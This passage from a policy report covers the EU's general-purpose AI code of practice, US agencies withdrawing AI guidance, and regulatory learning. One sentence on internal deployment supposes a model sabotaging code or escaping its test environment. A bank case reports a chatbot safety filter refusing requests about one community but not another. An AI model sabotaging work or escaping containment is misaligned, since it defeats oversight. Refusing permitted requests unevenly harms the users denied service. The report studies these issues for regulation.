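| Version | Date | Independent testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Required for all models with systemic risk |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Required only for some risks, and only if the developer can find a qualified assessor |
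| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Still required, despite requests to make it optional |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions |

The first draft would have gone further than the Act by making external testing compulsory. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act's preamble allows "internal or independent external testing".

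Developers told the experts that there were few qualified testers and that the rule could become a pre-approval system. Other participants wanted compulsory testing, or an even stricter rule. The experts compromised in the second draft. A developer needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. For example, a model that was much better at chemistry than its predecessors might need outside testing for chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. The developer could also disagree with the assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

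Companies kept lobbying for changes after the third draft. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that tech industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommended that the experts make external assessment voluntary.

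According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code requires external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. This is close to the compromise of December 2024, so the first round of comments seems to have changed this rule more than all the later rounds did. The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators.

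### Who had the most influence?

Developers had better access to the experts than anyone else. They were invited to special workshops, while most other participants met the experts only in four large online meetings where few could speak. Critics thought this gave developers too much influence over their own rules. The usual reply is that only developers can sign the code, and they know best how the models work. Article 56 also lets developers participate in the drafting, while others may only "support the process".

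Both points are fair, but the developers' main advantage was probably that they could refuse to sign. The code would have been nearly useless without the leading companies' signatures, and the experts drafting it knew this.

Even so, the companies didn't get everything they wanted. The lobbying paper also included requests for the experts to remove harmful manipulation from the list of systemic risks and to limit the copyright rules on web crawling to robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and other standards still to be developed. The final code keeps manipulation on the list and requires developers to obey both robots.txt and other "appropriate" machine-readable signals. Some other requirements did become lighter. For example, the second draft required developers to review their safety frameworks every six months, while the final version normally requires a review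 every 12. One paper is too little evidence to measure the industry's influence, and a fuller account may have to wait because the experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement that lasts until July 2030.

Groups concerned with fundamental rights seem to have lost more. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which may be more likely and already affect people. The final code requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer must also consider threats to fundamental rights when it looks for other systemic risks, but it decides for itself whether its model poses such a threat.

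Marcelin and Apraxine report that none of the first three drafts satisfied the participants and that reactions to the final version were mixed. Some large technology companies complained that it went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups and copyright holders acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

### What a signature is worth

A developer that signs the code gets simpler supervision. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code. It also promised to treat signatories that couldn't implement all of it at once as acting in good faith. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

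Signing the code doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards. Both *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) incorrectly state that the code provides one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly states that the code can't discharge the duty itself. The final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory that did everything in the code had broken the Act, though this would be hard to reconcile with its having called the code adequate.

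A developer that doesn't sign the code has to report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these developers may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own safety process costs €2 million a year and would satisfy the Act, while following the code costs €3 million. If the developer doesn't sign, it spends another €500,000 on the gap analysis and €1 million on answering extra questions. Signing is then €500,000 cheaper, even though the code requires more than the law. Parrillo found this kind of pressure in the United States among firms that deal with a regulator repeatedly.

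### Who has signed

As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with much smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The list had 26 names in August 2025. Some of the smaller companies are no longer on it, and the Commission gives no reason there.

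xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly allows a partial signature only in the opposite case, where a developer without a systemic-risk model leaves out the safety chapter. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway, and in practice treats the three chapters almost as separate codes.

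Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and is still not on the list of signatories. Neither are the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They all have to meet the Act's duties if they offer their models in the EU, so not signing mainly changes how they prove compliance. It also means the AI Office starts out knowing less about them.

### How the code stays up to date

The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It may update the text sooner if the technology or the risks change. But it has to invite the signatories to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. Every update therefore gives companies an opportunity to leave or renegotiate, which is a good reason not to update often. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the text in the 17 months since publication.

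The experts tried to reduce the need to update the code by making developers revise their own documents. Each signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses risks and what it will do as they grow. It must keep this framework at the state of the art and review it every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident or a major change in what its models can do. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version within five business days, with a list of changes. Safety practice can therefore change without changes to the code, provided companies are honest about what the state of the art is.

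The code's own wording still needs clarifying, and signatories discuss it with the AI Office in a taskforce that the office chairs. The civil society project CADE reports on the taskforce's fourth meeting, held on 17 July 2026, in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. At the meeting, the AI Office discussed how information about the use of models after release could improve risk assessments, and what developers have to tell copyright holders about their web crawlers.

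A taskforce can settle a question much faster than a new round of drafting with 1,400 people. However, it appears to consist of the companies that signed the code and their regulator, so the copyright holders and NGOs that helped draft the code have less say in how it is interpreted. Developers that haven't signed may also miss explanations that would help them with their gap analysis. The Commission's FAQs are open to everyone, but they deal mostly with procedure, such as how to sign.

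### Who inside a company is responsible?

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. This measure requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also describe this arrangement in their safety frameworks.

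In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risks, the head of research might own them, a central risk team might monitor them, and internal auditors might check everyone's work. A company with 60 employees may not have a risk team or any auditors. It might want to know whether the head of research can also monitor the risks, or whether that would defeat the purpose of separating the roles.

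The consultation may have created some of this uncertainty. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, the first draft placed responsibility and oversight at executive and board level. Participants pointed out that companies have different structures, and the experts made the wording more flexible in the second draft. That was reasonable, but a flexible rule leaves each company to work out what it requires, and the Commission then needed a report to help them.

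The report came out 475 days after the code, 452 days after the duties began and 87 days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Signatories had to assign the responsibilities and describe them in their frameworks before then. If the report's checklist differs from what they did, they will have to decide whether to reorganise.

According to its summary, the report relies on the usual methods of legal interpretation and on best practices from other safety-critical industries. Most of this material was available in July 2025, and waiting would have been worthwhile only if the Commission had used the time to study how companies organised themselves. Correcting a mistake would also have been fairly cheap, since changing who reports to whom costs much less than retraining a model. In the model of timing described earlier, a regulator that learns little by waiting and can correct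 its errors cheaply should publish early.

The report's legal weight is also unclear. It is neither a formal guideline nor part of the code, so following its checklist doesn't guarantee a company protection, though a company that ignores the checklist may still have to explain why. The detailed checklist covers only one of the code's 40 measures, so the Commission would need to work much faster to clarify many of the others before the first review.

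### Agents and models that companies use internally

AI models have changed a lot since July 2025. Many now work as agents for hours at a time, and developers use new models heavily within their own companies before releasing them.

The experts anticipated the first change, writing in the second draft that models used in agents might need additional measures. The final code contains no separate measures for agents, but it requires developers to consider the software into which others may foreseeably build a model, and the computing power available to it. It also includes loss of control among the four risks that developers must assess. A developer whose model can operate a browser and write its own code therefore can't assess it as if it only answered questions. The code doesn't specify details such as how long a test of an agent should run or which tools the agent should have during it.

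A company's safety framework has to take into account the models it is developing or using internally, as well as those it sells. But the code requires a full risk assessment only "before placing the model on the market" and again after certain later changes. During development, the company can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, has thousands of copies write its software until June, and then releases it. The full assessment might not be due until shortly before the release. If the lighter tests reveal a problem in February, the company has to look more closely or bring the full assessment forward. If the tests miss the problem, the model could work inside the company for months without a full assessment, and those months may be the most dangerous for a model that might sabotage code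 or escape its test environment.

The AI Office could fix much of this without changing the code. Samwald and colleagues wrote that, because AI develops so quickly, signatories should interpret the code according to its purpose and in line with any guidance from the AI Office. Guidance that treated widespread internal use as a trigger for the full assessment would fit that purpose. Companies might reasonably object that it contradicts the wording, since the code specifies when the assessment is due. A formal update would be legally safer but slower. So far the AI Office seems to have done neither, although it began asking developers about such risks in its information requests after August 2026.

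The code's general principles have aged fairly well, but the explanations haven't kept up. The first detailed report covered company organisation, though developers probably needed answers about agents and internal use more urgently.

### The code on AI-generated content

The EU used much the same method for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code covers the Article 50 transparency duties for image and text generators and for people who publish deepfakes. Drafting began in November 2025, the first draft followed on 17 December, and the Commission planned to finish the text in May or June 2026.

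That schedule allowed about seven months for drafting, compared with more than nine for the general-purpose code. A final text on 30 June comes 33 days before the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models had ten days fewer, but nobody could fine them for the first year, a delay that the transparency duties did not include.

The short lead time is also a bigger problem for the labelling code than for the general-purpose code. The general-purpose code applies to a few dozen companies, most of which helped to write it and knew roughly what was coming. The labelling rules also cover advertising agencies, small publishers and others that use AI tools, many of which had probably never heard of the drafts.

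## Revising and withdrawing guidance: US agencies since 2025

US agencies were removing or rewriting guidance they had already published while the EU was still issuing its first guidance on the AI Act. An agency can withdraw guidance about as easily as it can issue it, because both steps are exempt from notice and comment. Firms that had based their compliance work on a document sometimes learned of its removal only when they could no longer open the web page.

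### What a withdrawal changes in law

Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it explained. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. In 2022 the CFPB explained in a circular that this requirement also applies to lenders whose algorithms are too complex to interpret easily. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but lenders must still give the reasons, and applicants who don't get them can still sue.

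The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes manuals for lawyers who represent consumers, advises them to keep using the reasoning in withdrawn documents, arguing that judges care more about the quality of the analysis than the agency's current position. That is mostly right, but after *Loper Bright*, judges give particular respect to readings an agency has held consistently. A withdrawn reading is therefore probably somewhat less persuasive.

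A change in enforcement policy also protects lenders less than it seems to. The CFPB has five years to sue over a violation of the credit law, so a lender that stopped giving reasons for denying credit in May 2025 could face a lawsuit until May 2030, 16 months after the next president takes office. In the meantime, state attorneys general can bring some cases under federal consumer law.

Whether companies are protected for having relied on guidance that is later withdrawn depends on the statute and the type of document. If the CFPB rescinds an official interpretation, the credit law still protects lenders for what they did in good faith to follow it before the change. This protection probably doesn't extend to the circulars, which the CFPB classed as statements of policy.

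### When an agency has to explain a change

The Supreme Court set the basic rule for agency policy changes in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

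Courts can weigh reliance on guidance when an agency reverses its position, as the Supreme Court did in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 the Department of Labor had accepted that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisers, who sell repairs. It stated this position first in an opinion letter and later in a staff handbook, then reversed it in a 2011 regulation with hardly any explanation. The Court refused to defer to the regulation, partly because dealers had based their pay arrangements on the old reading for decades.

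In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the government argued that nobody could rely on an immigration policy that expressly conferred no rights. The Supreme Court answered that this disclaimer might weaken people's claims of reliance, but the agency still had to consider them before ending the policy.

When guidance is vague, firms have a much harder time showing that an agency departed from it. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), e-cigarette makers argued that the FDA had rejected their applications for lacking evidence its guidance had not clearly required. The Supreme Court found the rejections sufficiently consistent with the guidance, which had been largely noncommittal about the evidence needed.

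These cases help firms less when an agency simply withdraws a document. A court will normally review only a final decision with legal consequences, and an agency can argue that removing a non-binding document has none. Even a firm that wins may only get a better explanation of the same decision, perhaps years later. Firms have a stronger claim if the agency tries to punish them for what they did before the change. When the *Fox* dispute returned to the Court in 2012, the Court set aside the FCC's findings against the broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice.

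### The hiring guidance that disappeared

On 27 January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, removed its AI guidance from its website. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* lists the removed documents, including 2023 advice that employers check whether their AI tools put protected groups at a disadvantage and a 2022 warning about software that screens out people with disabilities. The EEOC also removed a fact sheet on wearable devices that it had published only in December 2024.

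The Department of Labor took down a bulletin on how using AI can break wage and leave laws, along with advice for federal contractors. President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and told agencies to review everything they had done under it.

In the 2023 document, the EEOC explained that an employer can be responsible for a discriminatory tool even if a vendor designed it. The removal of the document did not change the law, though an employer that noticed it might have concluded that it was no longer responsible for vendors' tools. On 16 May 2025, 109 days after the removal, a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 proceed with a nationwide collective claim against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants.

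The EEOC removed its guidance on what employers should avoid when using AI, but its official enforcement plan for 2024–2028 still made discrimination through employers' use of AI a priority. Cooley notes that only a quorum of commissioners could change the plan, and the EEOC then lacked one.

### Sixty-seven documents in one notice

The CFPB was more open about what it was removing. On 12 May 2025 it listed 67 withdrawn documents in one notice. NCLC counts 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other documents among them.

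Two of them mention algorithms in their titles: the 2022 circular on explaining loan rejections, and a November 2024 circular on employers that buy background files or algorithmic scores to make decisions about workers. The CFPB had explained that these employers must follow credit reporting law, for example by getting the worker's permission first. In a third circular, on sample forms for rejection letters, the CFPB also addressed AI, warning lenders not to pick the closest reason on a checklist if the algorithm had rejected the applicant for something else.

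In its Federal Register notice, the CFPB gave three reasons for withdrawing the 67 documents. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on firms. It was also cutting back on enforcement and so needed less guidance. Finally, it thought firms' reliance on the documents was no reason to keep them, since firms know that guidance is generally not binding. The last reason resembles the argument that failed in *Regents*, although the CFPB did at least discuss reliance, in one paragraph covering all 67 documents.

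That treatment suits documents with stricter requirements than the law's, but not documents in which an agency had told firms that something was allowed. In 2020, for example, the CFPB advised that some apps that pay workers part of their wages early were not offering credit. It rescinded that opinion in January 2025. The May notice then withdrew both the opinion and its rescission, as NCLC points out, so an app company could not tell from the notice whether it was a lender. In December 2025 the CFPB issued a new opinion, again in the companies' favour.

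The CFPB withdrew at least one of the 67 documents properly. On 15 May it separately rescinded an interpretation of states' power to enforce federal consumer law and explained why it now thought the interpretation was wrong, according to Reg Report's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states’ enforcement of CFPA* (2025). That explanation gives lawyers reasoning they can challenge. For most of the other documents, firms learned that the CFPB no longer supported its earlier reading but not how it now interpreted the law.

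The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also found procedural problems. Its report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) records that the CFPB prepared no cost-benefit analysis and took no public comments. GAO treated the withdrawal as a major rule, which normally can't take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it. The Senate received it on 27 October, so the earliest effective date would have been 26 December, more than seven months after the one the CFPB set. Firms have little recourse, because the statute bars most court challenges over such lapses.

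### Two tests for AI-assisted inventions

The Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions rather than only withdrawing it. Only a person can be an inventor under US law, so applicants who used AI need to know how much a person has to contribute. In its earlier guidance, dated 13 February 2024, the Office applied a test that courts use for joint inventors, which required each named person to have contributed significantly to the invention.

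On 28 November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office rescinded its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It now uses the joint-inventor test only when more than one person may have contributed to an invention. Someone who worked alone with AI has to meet the traditional test by having formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

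Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that block a certain protein, picks one of its 50 suggestions and shows that it works. Under the 2024 guidance, recognising a useful output was not necessarily enough to make the chemist an inventor, but designing the prompt to solve a particular problem might have been. The traditional test in the 2025 guidance could be harder to meet, even though that guidance sounds friendlier to applicants, because it is hard to see how the chemist had a definite idea of the molecule before the AI suggested it.

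The 2024 guidance lasted 21 months, but a patent can last 20 years from the date of application. Courts don't have to follow that guidance or its replacement when they decide whether a patent is valid. A careful applicant should therefore keep enough records of prompts, outputs and later changes to argue the case under both tests.

### One heart-risk calculator, two FDA texts

The FDA rewrote two guidance documents on 6 January 2026. One explains when software that helps doctors make decisions counts as a medical device, and the other covers wellness products such as fitness trackers. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. The third requires the software to support a health professional's decision, and the FDA interprets this as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction.

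*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The difference is clearest in software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event.

| What the software does | FDA's 2022 text | FDA's 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Regulated device | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
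| Also uses genetic data with no established relevance | Regulated device | Regulated device |
| Predicts an event within the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Regulated device, needs review before sale |

In 2022, the FDA wrote that any risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. Under the new guidance, the maker of a simple calculator can avoid a costly review. A forecast for the next 24 hours needs review, but the FDA left unclear whether one for the next 30 days does.

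The calculator's legal status is also uncertain. Gonzalez and Newberger read the text as leaving the calculator outside the exemption, with the FDA choosing not to enforce the rules against it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists the same calculator among products that may satisfy the third criterion. If Gonzalez and Newberger are right, a future commissioner could start enforcement without changing the FDA's reading of the law.

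The FDA reversed its position even faster in the wellness document. In July 2025 it warned WHOOP that its wristband's feature for estimating blood pressure was a medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. WHOOP publicly disagreed. Less than six months after the warning, the FDA gave a very similar wristband as an example of a wellness product.

More cautious firms did worse. Gonzalez and Newberger report that smaller companies used to ask the FDA about products resembling those of large technology companies, and the FDA told them that their products were devices. The smaller companies lost time or dropped features by asking, while the larger ones were already selling their products. Gonzalez and Newberger are lawyers describing only their own clients' experience, but their account fits Givati's argument about why firms avoid asking.

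The FDA published both documents without taking comments first, although it normally seeks comments before making significant changes. Arnold & Porter infers that the agency treated them as minor revisions, but thinks the changes look too large for that. Opponents might be able to challenge the documents in court on the ground that the FDA should have taken comments first.

Commenters might have caught a problem in the FDA's wellness guidance. In one passage, the agency allows a product to show clinical values if the maker has validated them. In another, it rules out clinical thresholds and lets a product suggest seeing a doctor only if the product doesn't call the reading abnormal. A maker can't easily tell which blood pressure reading should trigger that suggestion, and a user who gets it won't know why.

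### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs. The deadline was 11 March 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*). The FTC issued only a proposal, on 1 July, 112 days late (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). It approved the proposal by two votes to none and took comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). It seems not to have published a final version by early December.

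The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers that serve the user's own aims. A company that secretly steers its system towards other aims, such as ideological ones, may therefore be deceiving its customers. Errors caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users what it does, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)).

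This could affect a vendor that adjusts its CV-ranking tool so that it doesn't disadvantage women. The FTC believes Colorado's AI law, as revised in May 2026, could make a vendor liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its tool, which gives the vendor a good reason to make the adjustment. But if the vendor doesn't tell employers, the FTC might call the adjustment deceptive, and complying with Colorado's law would be no defence. The vendor can probably satisfy both the FTC and Colorado's law by disclosing the adjustment prominently, though it is still unclear what the disclosure has to contain.

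The law firm ZwillGen calls the executive order's approach a notable reversal, because the FTC had previously treated algorithmic bias itself as a legal risk. A vendor that followed the earlier advice and corrected for bias now has to worry about how it described the correction.

The statement would have limited force even in final form. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that a policy statement can't override any state law that the FTC Act doesn't already override. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI outputs are neutral and reliable to begin with. In its comments, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) cited a 2017 Justice Department memo against improper guidance.

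The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement. The FTC had no duty to ask, whereas the FDA did not seek comments that its own regulation seems to require. Asking for comments has taken time, but it gave vendors and states a chance to object before the FTC acted on its theory.

### Is it better to withdraw quickly?

The best argument for withdrawing guidance quickly is that firms often follow it whether or not it binds them, so a wrong interpretation keeps doing harm until the agency withdraws it. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) says some firms may have treated the CFPB's guidance as mandatory to avoid trouble. The CFPB had also issued most of those documents without notice and comment, so it is hard to argue that it owed the public a long procedure before withdrawing them. Some guidance is also unworkable.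 Gonzalez and Newberger describe the disclosures the FDA seemed to demand in 2022 as virtually impossible for developers to make.

Whether an agency should withdraw all its guidance before reviewing it depends on how much of it is bad. If, for example, each bad document costs firms 10 a month and each good one is worth 4 a month to firms and consumers, withdrawing all 67 documents helps only if at least 20 are bad. If 15 are bad, withdrawal saves 150 a month but loses 208. The CFPB published no such estimate. It could also have withdrawn only the worst documents before the review, which would have been better than withdrawing all or none of them, as long as officials could recognise the worst ones.

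The losses probably fall mostly on small firms, which are the least able to pay for advice to replace a withdrawn circular. Not all well-advised firms were pleased either. Within a month, Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) complained in *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty* that the withdrawal had made the industry less certain.

Frequent reversals reduce the value of the next document as well. The table shows how long some of the guidance lasted.

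| Guidance | Published | Withdrawn or replaced | Lasted about |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC on AI and disability | May 2022 | January 2025 | 32 months |
| EEOC on AI and hiring discrimination | May 2023 | January 2025 | 20 months |
| EEOC on wearables | December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 month |
| CFPB on algorithms and loan rejections | June 2022 | May 2025 | 35 months |
| CFPB on algorithmic scores for workers | November 2024 | May 2025 | 6 months |
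| Patent Office on AI-assisted inventions | February 2024 | November 2025 | 21 months |
| FDA on decision support software | September 2022 | January 2026 | 39 months |
| FDA on wellness products | September 2019 | January 2026 | 75 months |

Six of the eight documents lasted less than three years. The table contains only guidance that agencies reversed, so it can't show how long guidance usually lasts. But it suggests that firms should be wary of documents from the last months of a presidency, especially on subjects where the parties disagree. A company that needs two years to build a product can't count on such a document still being in effect at launch.

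Nobody seems to have measured what firms did after these withdrawals. Researchers could start by comparing employers' bias testing before and after January 2025 in states with and without their own AI hiring laws. If testing fell only in states without such laws, the federal guidance had probably been prompting some of it. The comparison would be imperfect because employers had known since the November election that a change was likely, and because they also expected less federal enforcement.

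### How to revise without surprise

The easiest improvement is to keep old versions online. In a 2021 recommendation on inoperative guidance, the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to publish many of the documents they have withdrawn, clearly labelled as no longer in force, and suggested including the date and reason for withdrawal and a link to any replacement. The EEOC instead took its AI documents offline, which leaves employers with the same problem of proof as taxpayers who had relied on IRS answers that were later replaced.

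An agency that replaces a document could also publish a comparison marking the changes. The FDA's staff presumably had one in January 2026, but outsiders had to make their own and came to different conclusions about the heart-risk calculator.

The Conference recommended in 2017 that agencies consider asking for public comment before modifying a policy statement, as well as before adopting one. If there is no time, they can take comments afterwards. A short comment period would have been appropriate before the FDA changed its wellness policy, which had been in place for more than six years and could have stayed in place for another month or two.

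Expiry dates are riskier. They force an agency to review a document, and firms know how long it is supposed to last. But a useful document can lapse because nobody renewed it, and firms may hold back investment as the date approaches. If guidance expired in February 2029, newly appointed officials would have to decide whether to renew it, whereas a review in 2027 would leave that decision to officials who know the document. Even then, a new administration could withdraw the guidance early.

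Vague advance warning can do harm. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in January 2026 that the agency planned to eliminate at least half of its guidance on software and digital health, but he did not specify which documents. Every developer that relies on any of this guidance now has a reason to wait. A list of the documents under review would have worried far fewer developers.

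Transition periods matter mainly when an agency becomes stricter. A maker that no longer needs approval can benefit at once, but one that suddenly needs it may have to stop selling while it gathers evidence. The FDA handled this well after the pandemic, when it ended the relaxed policies that had let many devices onto the market. It gave makers 180 days from 11 May 2023 to apply for normal authorisation, and those that applied in time could generally keep selling while it reviewed their applications. It could do the same if it ever ends its leniency towards heart-risk calculators. Extra time to adapt can also encourage firms to launch before they know whether the regulator will interpret a rule more strictly, as the earlier example of the CV vendor showed.

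An agency can protect firms' past conduct by promising in the withdrawal notice not to penalise them for having followed the old text. The CFPB promised not to prioritise action against firms that ignored the withdrawn guidance, but gave no such assurance to those that had relied on its more permissive opinions. An agency would give up little by protecting firms that relied on its guidance if most had done so honestly, though the promise should exclude those that knew the interpretation was wrong.

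None of these promises binds the next administration or private plaintiffs. A regulation is harder to reverse because the agency has to go through notice and comment again, but it takes much longer to make. IAPP estimates that an FTC trade regulation rule takes about seven years, which is far too slow for most questions about AI. Firms mostly depend on Congress for protection that outlasts a change of government. Congress wrote good-faith defences into the wage and credit laws but has not done so for AI in general.

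## Feeding experience back into the rules: sandboxes, incidents and reviews

Most of the US agencies' reversals followed a change of leadership, not new evidence about how the guidance had worked. A regulator can also revise guidance because firms' experience has exposed a problem. For example, a vendor of a searchable CV database might not know when its product stops being an exempt filing tool and becomes a high-risk ranking system. It would ask its national authority, which would record the question. If the AI Office collected such records from all 27 member states and found that many vendors had the same question, the Commission could add an example to the guidelines.

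Cases can get lost at every step. Suppose 100 vendors have this problem but only 20 mention it to an authority. If the authorities record half of those cases and pass on half of what they record, the AI Office hears about five and may reasonably conclude that the problem is rare.

### Three models of learning under the AI Act

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) sorts learning activities by the type of AI system, by what the law protects (such as health or fundamental rights) and by how people learn. For example, a company learns by testing its own system, and an authority learns by investigating one. A table compares 14 such activities with 23 ways of revising the rules, from writing a standard to amending the Act. Lewis and colleagues expect a useful link in nearly all of the 322 combinations. This shows how much coordination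 the Act needs, but an office with few staff can't tell from the table where to start.

Their most practical proposal is a common, machine-readable format for recording what firms and authorities learn. Without one, if vendors in three countries struggle with the same definition, one authority might file the problem under "profiling", another under "scope" and a third under "data protection", and an official searching the records may never connect the three entries.

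*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who relays the information. It places firms at the bottom, the Commission at the top, and national authorities, standards bodies and the AI Office in between. This middle level passes pressure to comply down to firms and evidence up to the Commission. The "bathtub" is sociologists' nickname for a diagram of this movement. The AI Office does nearly every job in the middle, since it enforces rules, advises firms, helps to produce codes and reports to the Commission. That should make it well informed, but it means complaints about a guideline may reach the Commission through the office that drafted it.

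*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, September 2026) models learning as five successive stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. A firm translates a legal requirement into something it can test, then runs the test and reports the result. Authorities pool the reports, and someone changes a product, a guideline or a law.

Researchers tried this out with a Luxembourg bank that wanted to check its customer chatbot for bias. The project expanded its list of bias categories, such as country of origin, from seven to 11 with help from people who dealt with customers every day. The bank's customer service team then sketched more than 100 test challenges in English, French and German. The chatbot didn't openly discriminate, but its safety filter refused some requests involving one community while allowing very similar requests involving another. The bank decided to adjust the filter.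 It had no duty to report the finding, so without the researchers' paper other banks would have had to discover the problem for themselves.

Nobody has tested whether any of these models makes regulators learn faster. Buscemi and colleagues, who include an official at the AI Office, acknowledge that their cases don't show that MARLA improved the outcome; showing that would take a controlled comparison.

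### Does learning need some uncertainty?

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue against settling legal questions too early. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but engineers, lawyers and officials understand that word differently, and nobody can define it in advance for every product. They have to work it out together on real systems, by choosing a test, seeing what it misses and choosing a better one. Some legal uncertainty lets them do this, and their attempts give the regulator evidence about what works.

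If a standards body fixes a detailed test too soon, firms may aim only to pass it and stop asking whether it measures the right thing. The test may also fit new kinds of AI badly, so the standards body has to keep adding specifications and the rules become more fragmented. Companies that have the most experts when the test is drafted may lock in a version that suits them. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore recommend standards with a common core but without overly detailed metrics and thresholds. They still want legal certainty in the long run, and they warn against using their argument to justify deliberately vague rules.

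Their evidence is suggestive at best. They cite a study of AI auditors, who developed many of their methods together while the law was unclear. They also cite a workshop on human oversight, whose participants found vague requirements a problem but valued the flexibility. Neither the study nor the workshop seems to have compared what people learn under vague rules with what they learn under precise ones.

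Meanwhile, firms have to comply. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues themselves cite surveys and studies that link the uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 vendors each spend €20,000 working out how to test for bias without guidance, for a total of €4 million. The regulator may learn a lot from the first few attempts, but the 200th will probably repeat what others have tried. If ten varied attempts would reveal most of the problems, the regulator could get nearly the same evidence for €200,000 by working with ten vendors and publishing what it found.

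A regulator also learns nothing from uncertainty if nobody records what firms do. New York's employers had plenty of room to interpret the city's hiring law, and the city seems to have learned very little from how they interpreted it.

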